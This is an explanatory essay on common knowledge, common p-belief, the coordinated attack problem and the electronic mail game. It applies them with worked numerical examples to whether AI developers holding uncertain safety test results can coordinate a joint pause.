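# Common knowledge and joint action among AI developers who share uncertain safety evidence

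## Why a shared safety finding may not lead to joint action

In philosophy, economics and computer science, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge* (Geanakoplos, 1992) describes it as the limit of a potentially endless chain of reasoning about who knows what. The concept helps explain why people who share information sometimes act on it together and sometimes do not. It matters for AI safety when several organisations hold imperfect evidence that an AI model is dangerous, and a response such as a pause in training or release is worthwhile only if enough of them take part. These organisations may be developers, which train and release advanced AI models, or auditors, which are outside bodies that test a developer's models or check its safety practices.

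Suppose that two developers test the same model, such as an openly released one that both use in their products, and each finds the same danger in it. Each would be willing to pause if the other did too, but neither wants to pause alone, because the other would carry on and the danger would remain. The first developer has seen only its own test results. Even if it suspects that the second has also found the danger, it has to judge whether the second expects it to pause, because the second won't pause alone either. Neither is confident enough, so both carry on, even though both understood the evidence, took the risk seriously, and would have preferred a joint pause.

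*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Each company must still judge what the others have found and what they will do about it.

### Private, mutual and common knowledge

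Formal analysis of such situations starts with a list of states, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. An event is a set of states. For example, the event that a model is dangerous consists of every state in which it is dangerous, whatever the tests show. Private information is what one party has observed and the others have not. It rules out some states, and the party knows an event if the event holds in every state that remains. A developer whose only evidence is clean test results may be unable to rule out states in which the model is dangerous and the tests missed it. In that case, the developer does not know that the model is safe.

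Everyone in a group can know a fact without realizing that the others know it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. The lateness is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again. The remark tells nobody anything new about the instructor, but it makes the lateness common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

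A remark can change what people do even when everyone already knows what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a barbecue version of a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. Two of the diners have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except her own, so everyone already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook says so aloud, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy diners wipe their faces at the second. Each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces, concluded from the cook's remark that she herself was messy, and wiped her face at the first ring.

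The diners cannot reason this way without the cook's announcement. As far as each messy diner knows, her own face might be clean. If it were, the other messy diner would see only clean faces and would have no reason to wipe her own. So before the cook spoke, both of them knew that someone was messy, but neither knew that the other knew it.

The cook's announcement is a public event, meaning one that cannot happen without everyone in the group knowing that it has happened. Such an event is common knowledge whenever it occurs. A meeting at which an auditor presents a result to all the developers in person is close to a public event. If the auditor instead sends each developer the same warning in a separate letter, without naming the other recipients, the developers have mutual knowledge of the warning but may not know that the others received it.

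A public announcement of a test result makes the announcement common knowledge. The danger itself becomes common knowledge only if the listeners all draw the same conclusion from the announcement and know this about each other. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. The guest learns from this that he knows he was at fault, but only because each of them can rely on the other to take the words in their ordinary sense. Statements about AI risk arguably lack such an ordinary sense. Two companies can read the same evaluation and disagree about whether the result is serious enough for a pause.

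### Two developers, two tests each

A numerical example helps show how much confidence is enough. In the original version, from Awaya and Krishna's *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs* (2025), two players decide whether to invest when conditions may be good or bad. In the version adapted here, two developers decide whether to pause over a model that may be dangerous or safe.

Before anyone tests the model, the probability that it is dangerous is 1/2. Each of the two developers runs two tests and sees only its own results. If the model is dangerous, each test misses the danger with probability 1/5, independently of the other tests. If the model is safe, no test reports danger. Each developer then chooses whether to pause, without seeing the other's choice. These numbers and the payoffs are common knowledge between the developers.

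Pausing costs an amount *c*, between 0 and 1. It returns 1 if the model is dangerous and both developers pause, and 0 otherwise. A developer that continues pays nothing and gains nothing. Its net payoffs are these:

| Developer's choice | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, and the model is dangerous | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Pause, and the model is safe | −*c* | −*c* |
| Continue, whatever the model is | 0 | 0 |

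Let *p* be the probability that a developer gives to the one favourable case, in which the model is dangerous and the other developer pauses. The expected payoff is *p* − *c* for pausing, where *c* is what a developer gives up by pausing, and 0 for continuing, so the developer pauses only if *p* is at least *c*. The action threshold is the lowest probability of a successful joint action at which taking part is worthwhile, and here it equals *c*. If *c* is 0.6, a developer has to think a successful joint pause at least 60 percent likely. Doubt that the model is dangerous and doubt that the other developer will pause both lower *p*.

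The tests deal with the doubt about the model. To update a probability on evidence, one drops the cases that the evidence excludes and asks what share of the remaining cases are dangerous. Imagine 50 models, 25 of them dangerous and 25 safe. Two tests both miss the danger with probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, so on average one of the 25 dangerous models passes both tests. All 25 safe models pass them too. A developer with two negative results is therefore looking at one of 26 models, and one of those 26 is dangerous. In symbols:

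P(dangerous | two negatives) = (1/2 × 1/25) / (1/2 × 1/25 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/26

That is just under 4 percent, down from 50. One negative result alone would have lowered it only to 1/6. Safe models never test positive, so a single positive result raises the probability of danger to 1, even if the developer's other test is negative.

Unlike the simple case, real safety evaluations can raise false alarms, and experts can dispute what a positive result means. Awaya and Krishna use their own version of this simplification because one piece of good news then settles the state of the world for a player, leaving uncertainty only about what the other player knows. They also consider inconclusive evidence, for which their main result needs stronger conditions. Lessons from the simple case may therefore not fully apply to real evaluations.

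The example also shows how far mutual knowledge can fall short of common knowledge. It has 17 possible states: one in which the model is safe and all four tests are negative, and 16 in which the model is dangerous, one for each pattern of results. The first developer knows of the danger in the 12 states where at least one of its own tests is positive. Both developers know of it in nine. Common knowledge would also require each developer to know that the other knows, but neither does in any of those nine states, because its own results never rule out that both of the other's tests were negative.

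A joint pause can succeed only if the model is dangerous, so a developer with two negative results gives success a probability of at most 1/26 and continues unless it would lose almost nothing by pausing. A developer with a positive result has to estimate the probability that the other company will pause, because its own decision depends on it.

### Assurance problems and social dilemmas

Whether that number matters depends on the payoffs. In an assurance problem, each party wants to take part if it is confident enough that the others will. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) works through an example that goes back to a story in Rousseau. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 regardless of what the other hunter does. A hunter who goes after deer gets 4 if the other joins in and 0 if he is alone. Deer is the better choice only if the probability that the other will join is more than 3/4. A hunter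 who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from deer, so he goes after hare. Subtracting 3 from each payoff and dividing by 4 gives the payoffs for two developers that have both found the danger and face a cost of 3/4.

In a social dilemma, each party does better by staying out, whatever the others do, but all would do better if all took part than if none did. Dawes defined the term along these lines in *Social Dilemmas* (1980), and his examples include pollution and energy use. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. With Skyrms's payoffs, a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Defecting gets the player 1 more however likely the other is to cooperate, so a player who learned everything the other knows and intends would still defect.

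Knowledge about others matters chiefly in assurance problems, where taking part is best only if all the others take part. The economist Amartya Sen named the assurance problem in 1967. As Hammond (2008) restates it in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, everyone would like to be assured that the others will take part, and without sufficient confidence in them, the best response is to stay out.

A developer can count on another to pause only to the extent that the other can count on it to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of dependence with the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who have lost each other in a department store. He should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that she will go there, which she will do only if she is confident enough that he will, and so on. Common knowledge would provide every level of this confidence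 at once, although later work found that a weaker condition, common belief with high probability, can take its place.

Even if two developers had common knowledge of the danger, they might not pause. If each expects the other to continue, each does best by continuing, just as a hunter in the stag hunt does best by hunting hare when the other hunts hare. They would still need a reason to expect each other to pause, such as an agreement or a precedent.

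An assurance problem can become a social dilemma if the payoffs change. The running example is an assurance problem partly because a developer that continues gains nothing from the other's pause. Suppose instead that it gains an advantage *b*, say in customers. A developer that is sure of the danger will then pause only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is at least *c*/(1 − *b*). With a cost *c* of 0.6, an advantage of 0.2 raises this threshold from 0.6 to 0.75. Once the advantage exceeds 0.4, no probability is high enough, and the problem becomes a social dilemma. Pausing would then require a change in the payoffs, because more information about the other developer could not make it worthwhile.

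Repetition can turn a social dilemma into an assurance problem, where the players' beliefs about each other matter again. Skyrms supposes that the players of his prisoner's dilemma will meet again with probability 0.6 after each round, and that each either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. Over the whole run of play, two cooperators get 7.5 each and two defectors get 5 each. When the types meet, the cooperator gets 4 and the defector 7. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, and its expected payoff is at least as high as that of defecting if the other player is a cooperator with a probability of at least 2/3. Developers that release one model after another do meet repeatedly, but the prospect of later rounds is a weak incentive if the danger could prevent those rounds from happening.

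The payoffs real developers face are a separate question. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing towards superintelligence face an assurance problem, which it calls a "trust dilemma". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* asks when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

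## 1969 to 1989: common knowledge is defined, and messages fail to produce it

When two developers face an assurance problem, each needs grounds to expect that the other will pause. Common knowledge of the danger would remove each developer's doubts about what the other has found, but they need a way to acquire it. The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how a public event can produce common knowledge, and in 1976 the economist Robert Aumann gave a definition precise enough to calculate with. Computer scientists and economists then found that messages over an unreliable channel cannot produce it, however many arrive.

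### How a public event generates common knowledge

Lewis wanted to explain conventions, such as the rule that drivers go on green and stop on red. Drivers can rely on the rule because each expects the others to follow it, expects them to expect the same of her, and so on. Nobody can think through an endless list of expectations, so Lewis looked for a few conditions that would imply the whole list.

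His account starts from a state of affairs that he calls a basis. Suppose that an auditor reads out a test result in a room with both developers present. In Lewis's sense, this briefing "indicates" danger to a developer if having reason to believe that the briefing took place would thereby give the developer reason to believe that the model is dangerous. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, restates Lewis's three conditions for a basis. Applied to the briefing, they are:

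1. Both developers have reason to believe that the briefing took place.
2. The briefing indicates to both that the model is dangerous.
3. The briefing indicates to both that both have reason to believe that it took place.

It follows that each developer has reason to believe that the model is dangerous. Each also has reason to believe that the other is aware of the briefing. If each can assume that the other would draw the same conclusion from it, each has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe the model is dangerous. The briefing therefore indicates this new conclusion to both of them, just as it indicated the danger, so the argument can be repeated, adding a level each time.

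Lewis's levels consist of reasons to believe, which a person can have without forming the belief, so his account doesn't require people with finite minds to hold infinitely many thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later regretted the term "common knowledge" because his conditions don't ensure that the shared belief is true. For example, an auditor's mistaken report, read aloud to a room of developers who trust it, would meet all three of his conditions.

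The weak step for AI developers is the assumption that the other developer would draw the same conclusion. Lewis required people to share standards of reasoning and background information, and to know that they do. If the second developer considers the auditor's test unreliable, or the first suspects that the second does, the argument stops after the first level. Namachivayam observes that Lewis was unclear about what he assumed here, and that most later formal work dropped both the shared standards and the basis.

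### Aumann's definition

Aumann represented what a person knows as an information partition, which divides the possible states into groups. The person can tell which group the true state is in, but cannot tell the states within a group apart. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a six-state example that fits two developers well if the states stand for grades of severity.

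Suppose a model's danger has a severity from 1 to 6, and a pause is warranted at 3 or above. The first developer's tests show only whether the severity is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} or {6}. The second developer's tests divide the scale into {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Each developer knows how the other's tests divide the scale but does not see the other's result.

If the severity is 4, the first developer knows that it is 4 or 5, and the second knows that it is 3 or 4. Both know that a pause is warranted. But the second cannot rule out a severity of 3, and at 3 the first developer would be unable to rule out 1 or 2. So the second does not know that the first knows. Repeating this check at each severity and each level gives the following:

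| Level of knowledge that a pause is warranted | Severities at which it holds |
|---|---|
| A pause is warranted | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Both know it | 4, 5, 6 |
| Both know that both know it | 5, 6 |
| Both know that both know that both know it | 6 |
| Common knowledge | 6 |

Aumann found a test for common knowledge that avoids checking the levels one by one. It uses chains of states that start at the true state, where each step goes to a state that at least one developer cannot tell apart from the previous one. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state that such a chain can reach. At severity 5, the first developer cannot rule out 4; at 4, the second cannot rule out 3; and at 3, the first cannot rule out 1, where no pause is warranted. This three-step chain is enough to show that the need for a pause is not common knowledge at severity 5. At severity 6, both developers know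 the exact state, so no chain reaches any other state.

The chains sort the six states into two blocks, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}. Aumann called this division the meet of the two partitions. Each block is a public event, and so is any combination of blocks. Aumann often gets credit for the first finite method of this kind, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Friedell's 1969 work came earlier. Aumann used the definition to prove a theorem about when two people can knowingly disagree.

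In the example with two tests each, a chain of two steps leads from a state where both developers have positive results to one where the model is safe. The first developer cannot rule out that the second's tests were both negative, and in that case the second could not rule out that the model is safe. Further steps reach all 17 states, so the developers have no common knowledge beyond what they shared before testing.

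The definition assumes that each party knows which states the other can tell apart. Liang notes that this is less restrictive than it looks, because a larger set of states can represent doubt about what the other can distinguish. If the first developer is unsure whether the second ran any tests, every state can be split into one in which it did and one in which it did not. This usually makes the chains longer and common knowledge harder to reach.

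### The coordinated attack problem

If private tests do not create common knowledge, the developers could try telling each other what they found. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which first appeared in 1984, studied what such communication can achieve. They described communication as moving a fact up a hierarchy of group knowledge. The lowest level is distributed knowledge, which a group has when its members could work the fact out by pooling what they know. For instance, one developer might know that a model can write working malware, and another that its safeguards fail under a certain kind of prompt, while neither knows both. The higher levels are someone knowing the fact, everyone knowing it, everyone knowing that everyone knows it, and, at the top, common knowledge.

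Some tasks need only a finite number of levels of "everyone knows". In the barbecue puzzle with *k* messy diners, *k* levels are enough for them to work out that their faces are messy, but *k* − 1 are not. Other tasks need common knowledge. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals on separate hills want to attack an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

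General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. Even if the message arrives, A does not know that it has, and will not risk attacking alone. B realizes this and sends back a confirmation. But B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm receiving it. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) credit Yemini and Cohen (1979) with proving that no number of successful deliveries is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack.

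The proof supposes that each general follows a fixed plan, which determines what he does from the messages he has received and the time on his clock. The plan must never lead one general to attack alone, and if no message arrives, neither attacks. At any point, it is possible that no further message will get through. The proof then proceeds by induction on the number of messages that arrive:

- **No messages arrive.** Neither general attacks, by assumption.
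- **One more message arrives.** Suppose that neither general attacks when exactly *n* messages arrive, and consider a case in which *n* + 1 do. Compare it with a case that is the same up to the last of these messages, except that this message and all later ones fail to get through. Its sender has received the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. Only *n* messages arrive in the comparison case, so he does not attack there, and he does not attack in the original case either. The other general would then be attacking alone, which the plan forbids, so he holds back too.

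The result for zero messages gives the result for one, that gives the result for two, and so on. The generals never attack.

Halpern and Moses explained this in terms of knowledge. They proved that whenever generals following a correct plan attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. They also proved that if any message can fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it. Each delivered message adds one level of knowing that the other general knows, and a safe attack requires infinitely many levels.

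The generals' problem assumes that silence means no attack, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* also notes that the generals begin without any plan to attack. Suppose instead that two developers have agreed in person to pause on a fixed date unless they hear otherwise. They can then both pause without exchanging a message. But by the same induction, no exchange over an unreliable channel could safely call the pause off. If neither side may ever act alone, messages over such a channel cannot change what both would do in silence.

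### Acting within a time window

A reliable channel does not by itself produce common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues consider a sender, Alice, whose messages to Bob always arrive within a fixed time, but with a delay that can vary. Suppose the limit is one day and the message carries no date. After a day, Alice knows that Bob has it, but Bob cannot tell whether it arrived on the day she sent it or a day later. So it takes a second day before Alice knows that Bob knows that she knows he has it, and each further round takes another day. They never reach common knowledge, even if the limit is a billionth of a second.

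A timestamp on the message changes this, provided that Alice and Bob share a clock. If she writes that she is sending it at noon on Monday, both know at noon on Tuesday that it must have arrived, and both know that the other knows. The message becomes common knowledge at that moment. Nobody can know that a fact is common knowledge before the others do, so everyone has to learn it at the same instant, and the timestamp and shared clock make that possible.

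Strictly speaking, then, common knowledge almost never arises in practice, because no two clocks agree perfectly and no two people hear an announcement at exactly the same moment. Even an auditor who addresses both developers in one room does not create common knowledge by this standard. Fagin and colleagues suggest measuring time more coarsely, in minutes instead of milliseconds, when the task does not depend on the difference. Alternatively, they suggest requiring less than perfect coordination.

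The generals might, for example, be content to attack within an hour of each other. If every message arrives within an hour, General A can send the order and attack at once, and General B can attack when it arrives. If every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time, the same plan ensures that if A attacks, B eventually will too.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that the old definition was too strict about timing. In their example, two generals without accurate clocks plan to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take between one and two hours. Under the traditional definition, the generals do not have common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But the plan works if one general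 prepares when she sends the emissary and the other prepares when the emissary arrives. The new definition ties knowledge to these events instead of to a single moment. When the sender dispatches the emissary, she knows that the receiver, when the emissary arrives, will know that she knew conditions would be good, and so on.

This solves most of the timing problem for developers, since a pause in training might last for weeks and a developer that starts a day before the other loses little. Failed messages are a more serious obstacle. Fagin and colleagues note that if messengers can be lost, the generals cannot even guarantee that they will attack within a given window of each other. An email between two companies is seldom lost, but a safety report can reach a company without reaching the executive who could order a pause, and the sender may have no way of finding out.

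### The electronic mail game

The generals refuse to run any risk of attacking alone, but most decision makers accept some risk. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a general who accepts some risk might still not attack, even after the hundredth confirmation. He replaced the ban on acting alone with payoffs and gave each message a known probability of failing.

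Two players each choose action A or action B. The situation is either *a*, which has a prior probability of more than 1/2, or *b*. The payoffs are as follows, where *L* is greater than *M* and both are positive:

| Situation | Both choose A | Both choose B | One player chooses B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *M* each | 0 each | −*L* for that player, 0 for the other |
| *b* | 0 each | *M* each | −*L* for that player, 0 for the other |

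Action A never leads to a loss. Action B yields a gain only if the situation is *b* and both players choose B. If it were common knowledge that the situation is *b*, both choosing B would be an equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by switching alone.

Only player 1 learns which situation holds. If it is *b*, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2. Player 2's computer automatically confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, and the exchange ends at the first failure. Each player then sees how many messages his own computer has sent and chooses an action.

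Suppose that player 1's computer has sent some messages and received no confirmation of the last one. There are two possible reasons. The last message may have failed, which has probability *e*. Or it may have arrived and the confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − *e*) × *e*. The probability that player 1's own message failed is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*)

This is always more than 1/2. The confirmation could fail only if the message had first got through, so it is more likely that the message failed. The same calculation applies to player 2 once his computer has sent at least one message.

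The rest of the argument, which Liang sets out in full, rules out action B for each number of messages in turn. It concerns equilibria in which player 1 chooses A on learning that the situation is *a*. If player 2 has received no messages, either the situation is *a*, or it is *b* and the first message failed. The first case is more likely, because *a* was more likely to begin with and the second case also requires a failed message. If player 2 chose B, he would probably lose *L* and would be less likely to gain *M*, which is smaller than *L*, so he chooses A.

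Now take player 1 when his computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. He knows that the situation is *b*. But with probability 1/(2 − *e*) his message failed, in which case player 2 has received nothing and will choose A. Even if player 2 is sure to choose B otherwise, player 1 can expect from B at most

−*L* × 1/(2 − *e*) + *M* × (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*)

This expected payoff is negative because the possible loss is both larger and more likely than the possible gain. Action A gives player 1 a payoff of 0, so he chooses A. If player 2's computer has sent one message, he assigns probability 1/(2 − *e*) to that message having been lost. In that case player 1 would be in the position just described and would choose A, so by the same calculation player 2 also chooses A. Repeating this argument for each higher message count shows that both players choose A however many messages have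 arrived.

### Two developers confirming a safety report

The running example needs only small changes to fit. The first developer now runs a test that always reveals whether the model is dangerous, and the second runs none. If the model is dangerous, the first developer's system sends a report, and the two systems confirm each other's messages in turn. The prior probability of danger is 1/2, pausing subtracts 0.6 from a developer's payoff, and each message fails with probability 0.1. A developer that knows the model is safe continues.

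If the second developer has heard nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous and the report failed is 1/11, or about 9 percent. That is far below the action threshold of 60 percent, so the second developer continues. If the first developer has found the danger and sent its report but received no confirmation, it puts the probability that the report failed at about 53 percent. The chance that the second developer will pause is therefore at most 47 percent, and the first continues as well. At every later message count, the developer waiting for a confirmation again sees at most a 47 percent chance that the other will pause.

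A more reliable channel does not help. If *e* falls to 0.01, the first developer will receive at least ten confirmations more than 80 percent of the time when the model is dangerous. It then knows that the second knows that it knows, and so on through twenty levels, but its confidence that the second will pause is still below one half. When a developer gets no reply to its last message, either that message or the reply was lost. The first is always more likely, and it leaves the other developer a step behind.

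The result depends on the cost of pausing. If it were 0.4 and *e* were 0.1, the developers could do well with a simple rule in which the first pauses when it finds the danger and the second pauses when it receives the report. Even without a confirmation, the first would put a 47 percent probability on the second pausing, which is enough to justify pausing because it exceeds 0.4. Rubinstein's condition that *L* exceeds *M* corresponds to a cost above one half.

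Whether messages make joint action possible also depends on who sends them. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and the riskier joint action becomes possible if messages fail rarely enough. An auditor could be the mediator, and one report from it to each developer would do more to enable a joint pause than any number of confirmations between them. Suppose the auditor sends both developers the same report, each copy fails with probability 0.1, and nobody confirms anything. A developer that receives the report is then 90 percent confident that the other has it too, so with a threshold of 60 percent, pausing on receipt is an equilibrium.

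Adding confirmations to such an arrangement can do harm, because they create a doubt that a single report would not have raised. Liang poses a problem in which two spies report to a central server, which notifies both once it has heard from both, collects their replies, and notifies them again. If messages seldom fail, an exchange that stops could have broken down at any of four roughly equally likely points, one of which leaves the other spy a message behind. Joint action then becomes impossible once the loss from acting alone is more than three times the gain from acting together, a higher threshold than in Rubinstein's game.

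*Faulty Communication* finds that the original result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. Developers that discuss a danger at a series of meetings that never include all of them could therefore end up no better off than the two who exchange emails. But the argument assumes that both sides reason through every possible number of messages, which people who think only a few steps ahead would not do.

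In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge can leave the players choosing A, while common knowledge would allow them both to choose B. This refuted what had been a natural assumption, that people would behave almost the same way under many levels of mutual knowledge as under common knowledge.

Liang points out that how surprising this is depends on what counts as being close to common knowledge. Rubinstein regarded a high message count as close to it. But when *e* is zero, the exchange never ends and neither player has any doubt, whereas with any positive *e*, however small, it always ends and each player thinks his own last message probably failed. On this view, the players were never close to common knowledge, because closeness should depend on how confident they are in each other rather than on how many levels of knowledge they have reached.

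## 1989 to 1999: common belief with high probability replaces common knowledge

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) formalized the idea that closeness to common knowledge depends on the parties' confidence in each other. They kept the endless chain of reasoning about what others know, but replaced knowledge at each step with belief of at least a given probability. Two developers can meet this condition with imperfect tests and an unreliable communication channel, and the condition is still strong enough to support a joint pause.

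### Belief with a minimum probability

A party *p*-believes an event if, given what it has observed, the event has a probability of at least *p*. The *p*-belief operator, written *B*, takes an event *E* and returns the set of states in which a particular party *p*-believes it:

*B*(*E*) = all states in which P(*E* | what the party has observed) ≥ *p*

In the example where each developer has two tests, let *E* be the event that the model is dangerous and let *p* be 0.9. A developer with at least one positive result assigns *E* a probability of 1, and a developer with two negative results assigns it 1/26. Applied to *E*, the first developer's operator therefore returns the states in which at least one of that developer's tests is positive. This set is also an event, so applying the second developer's operator to it gives the states in which the second developer 0.9-believes that the first 0.9-believes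 that the model is dangerous.

Belief of this kind resembles knowledge in some ways. A party is certain of its own beliefs, and if it *p*-believes an event, it also *p*-believes anything that the event implies. But a party that knows each of two things also knows that both are true, whereas it can *p*-believe each of them without *p*-believing that both are true. Someone about to roll a die 0.8-believes that she won't roll a five, because the probability is 5/6, and likewise that she won't roll a six. The probability that she rolls neither is 4/6, so she does not 0.8-believe that. Because of this difference, definitions of approximate common knowledge that sound alike can lead to different results.

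### Monderer and Samet's theorem

A fact is common *p*-belief when everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on without end. When *p* is 1, this is essentially common knowledge. Monderer and Samet, like Aumann, found a test that doesn't require checking every level.

Their test uses *p*-evident events, which everyone *p*-believes, or considers at least *p* likely, whenever they occur. Someone may be unsure that a *p*-evident event has occurred, whereas everyone knows when a public event has. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, state the theorem for any finite group and for evidence that can vary continuously. It says that a fact is common *p*-belief in a given state exactly when that state belongs to some *p*-evident event throughout which everyone *p*-believes the fact.

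To see why such an event is enough, call it *F*. Whenever *F* occurs, everyone *p*-believes the fact, which is the first level. Everyone then also thinks *F* at least *p* likely, so everyone must think it at least *p* likely that everyone *p*-believes the fact, which is the second level. The second level also holds whenever *F* occurs, so the same step gives the third level, and so on.

The other half of the proof starts from the endless list. Let *C* be the event that every level holds. Each level implies the one below it, because a party that *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes the fact must *p*-believe the fact itself, since it cannot be wrong about its own beliefs. Each level is therefore an event contained in the one before, and *C* is their intersection. Whenever *C* occurs, each party gives every level a probability of at least *p*. These probabilities converge to the probability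 the party gives *C*, which must then be at least *p* too. So *C* is *p*-evident, and everyone *p*-believes the fact whenever *C* occurs.

The theorem reduces an infinite list of conditions to two probabilities for each party, the one it assigns to the fact when *F* occurs and the one it assigns to *F* itself. The parties can have different prior probabilities, which matters because developers often disagree about how dangerous a model is likely to be before anyone tests it.

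### Solving the two-developer example

Let *F* be the event that the model is dangerous and both developers have at least one positive result. It occurs in nine of the 17 states, and whenever it does, each developer is certain of the danger. Each then needs to know how likely it is that the other has a positive result too. If the model is dangerous, the other's two tests both miss the danger with probability 1/25, so

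P(the other has a positive result | own positive result) = 1 − 1/25 = 0.96

The event *F* is therefore 0.96-evident, and whenever it occurs, the danger is common 0.96-belief, though never common knowledge. The level cannot be higher than 0.96, because neither developer is ever more than 96 percent confident that *F* has occurred.

Suppose each developer plans to pause if it has a positive result and to continue otherwise. A developer with a positive result expects the joint pause to succeed with probability 0.96, so pausing is worthwhile at any cost *c* up to 0.96. A developer with two negative results expects the joint pause to succeed with probability 1/26 × 24/25, or about 0.037, so it prefers to continue at any cost above that. The plan is therefore an equilibrium when *c* is between about 0.037 and 0.96, because neither developer can do better by departing from it.

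With a cost of 0.6, this comes close to what the developers could achieve if every danger were common knowledge. If the model is dangerous, both pause about 92 percent of the time, one pauses alone about 8 percent, and both miss the danger less than 0.2 percent. Each developer's average payoff from a dangerous model is about 0.35, compared with 0.4 under common knowledge. One test each would make *F* only 0.8-evident, and three each would make it 0.992-evident.

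The plan is one equilibrium, and another is for both developers to continue regardless of what they find. Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, shows that common *p*-belief identifies the largest equilibrium in games of this kind, the one with joint action in the most states. In this game, *p* equals the cost of pausing.

A *p*-evident event also does not guarantee that a plan built on it is an equilibrium, because parties who are not supposed to act may prefer to. Suppose each developer plans to pause only if both of its tests are positive. If the model is dangerous, a given developer gets two positive results with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the event that both developers get two positive results is 0.64-evident. At a cost of 0.6, a developer with two positive results is willing to pause. But a developer with one positive result is just as certain of the danger and just as confident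 that the other will pause, so it would rather pause than follow the plan.

### Behaviour close to that under common knowledge

Monderer and Samet showed that the example reflects a general result for games with finitely many players and actions. The result concerns strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by switching alone. As Morris and Shin (1996) state it in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, if some behaviour is a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, there is a *p* below 1 such that it is still a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are only common *p*-belief. So if the payoffs are common *p*-belief most of the time, with *p* close enough to 1, the players can behave almost always as they would under common knowledge.

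The result holds because in a strict equilibrium, each player's action remains his best choice even if he slightly doubts that the others will play their parts. In Skyrms's stag hunt, for example, deer is the better choice for a hunter who is more than 75 percent certain that the other will join him. Suppose that each player plays his part whenever the payoffs are common *p*-belief. Common *p*-belief is itself *p*-evident, so each player is then at least *p* confident that the others will play their parts too. If *p* is higher than the confidence each player needs, nobody wants to switch.

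Common *p*-belief is also necessary in many cases. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) considers two players who each know of some situations in which they would never take part in a joint action. He proves that neither will take part unless it is confident enough that the absence of these situations is common *p*-belief, where *p* is the action threshold. In the running example, the developers can pause together at a cost of 0.96 but never at 0.97. Discussing their intentions further would not help, because neither can be more than 96 percent confident that the other has found the danger.

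### Why the electronic mail game is not a counterexample

Rubinstein's players can fail to act however many messages arrive. Morris and Shin point out that this does not contradict Monderer and Samet's result, which does not apply here because, for any *p* of 1/2 or more, the opportunity is never common *p*-belief between the players.

They show this one level of belief at a time. Both players *p*-believe that conditions are right once one message has arrived. Until player 1 receives a confirmation, however, he thinks it more likely than not that his message did not arrive. The second level, at which both *p*-believe that both *p*-believe it, therefore holds only once a confirmation has also arrived. Each further level needs another message, and the exchange always stops after finitely many messages, so some level always fails.

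Morris and Shin compare this with a simpler arrangement, in which the first party sends one message and nobody confirms it. In the two-developer version, where each message fails with probability 0.1, the relevant event is that the first developer finds the danger and its report arrives. When this happens, the second developer is certain of it, and the first gives it a probability of 0.9. The event is 0.9-evident, so the developers can both pause at any cost up to 0.9. With confirmations, the first developer, while waiting for a reply, is only 47 percent confident that its report arrived.

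The developers could also avoid the problem by signing a binding agreement before the test. Under it, the first pauses if it finds the danger, and the second pauses if it receives the report. Suppose that pausing subtracts 0.6 from a developer's payoff and that confirmations go back and forth as before. If the model is dangerous, the agreement is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average to the first developer and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second, so both have reason to sign. Without the agreement, the first would not pause if it received no confirmation, which happens 19 percent of the time, and the second would anticipate this.

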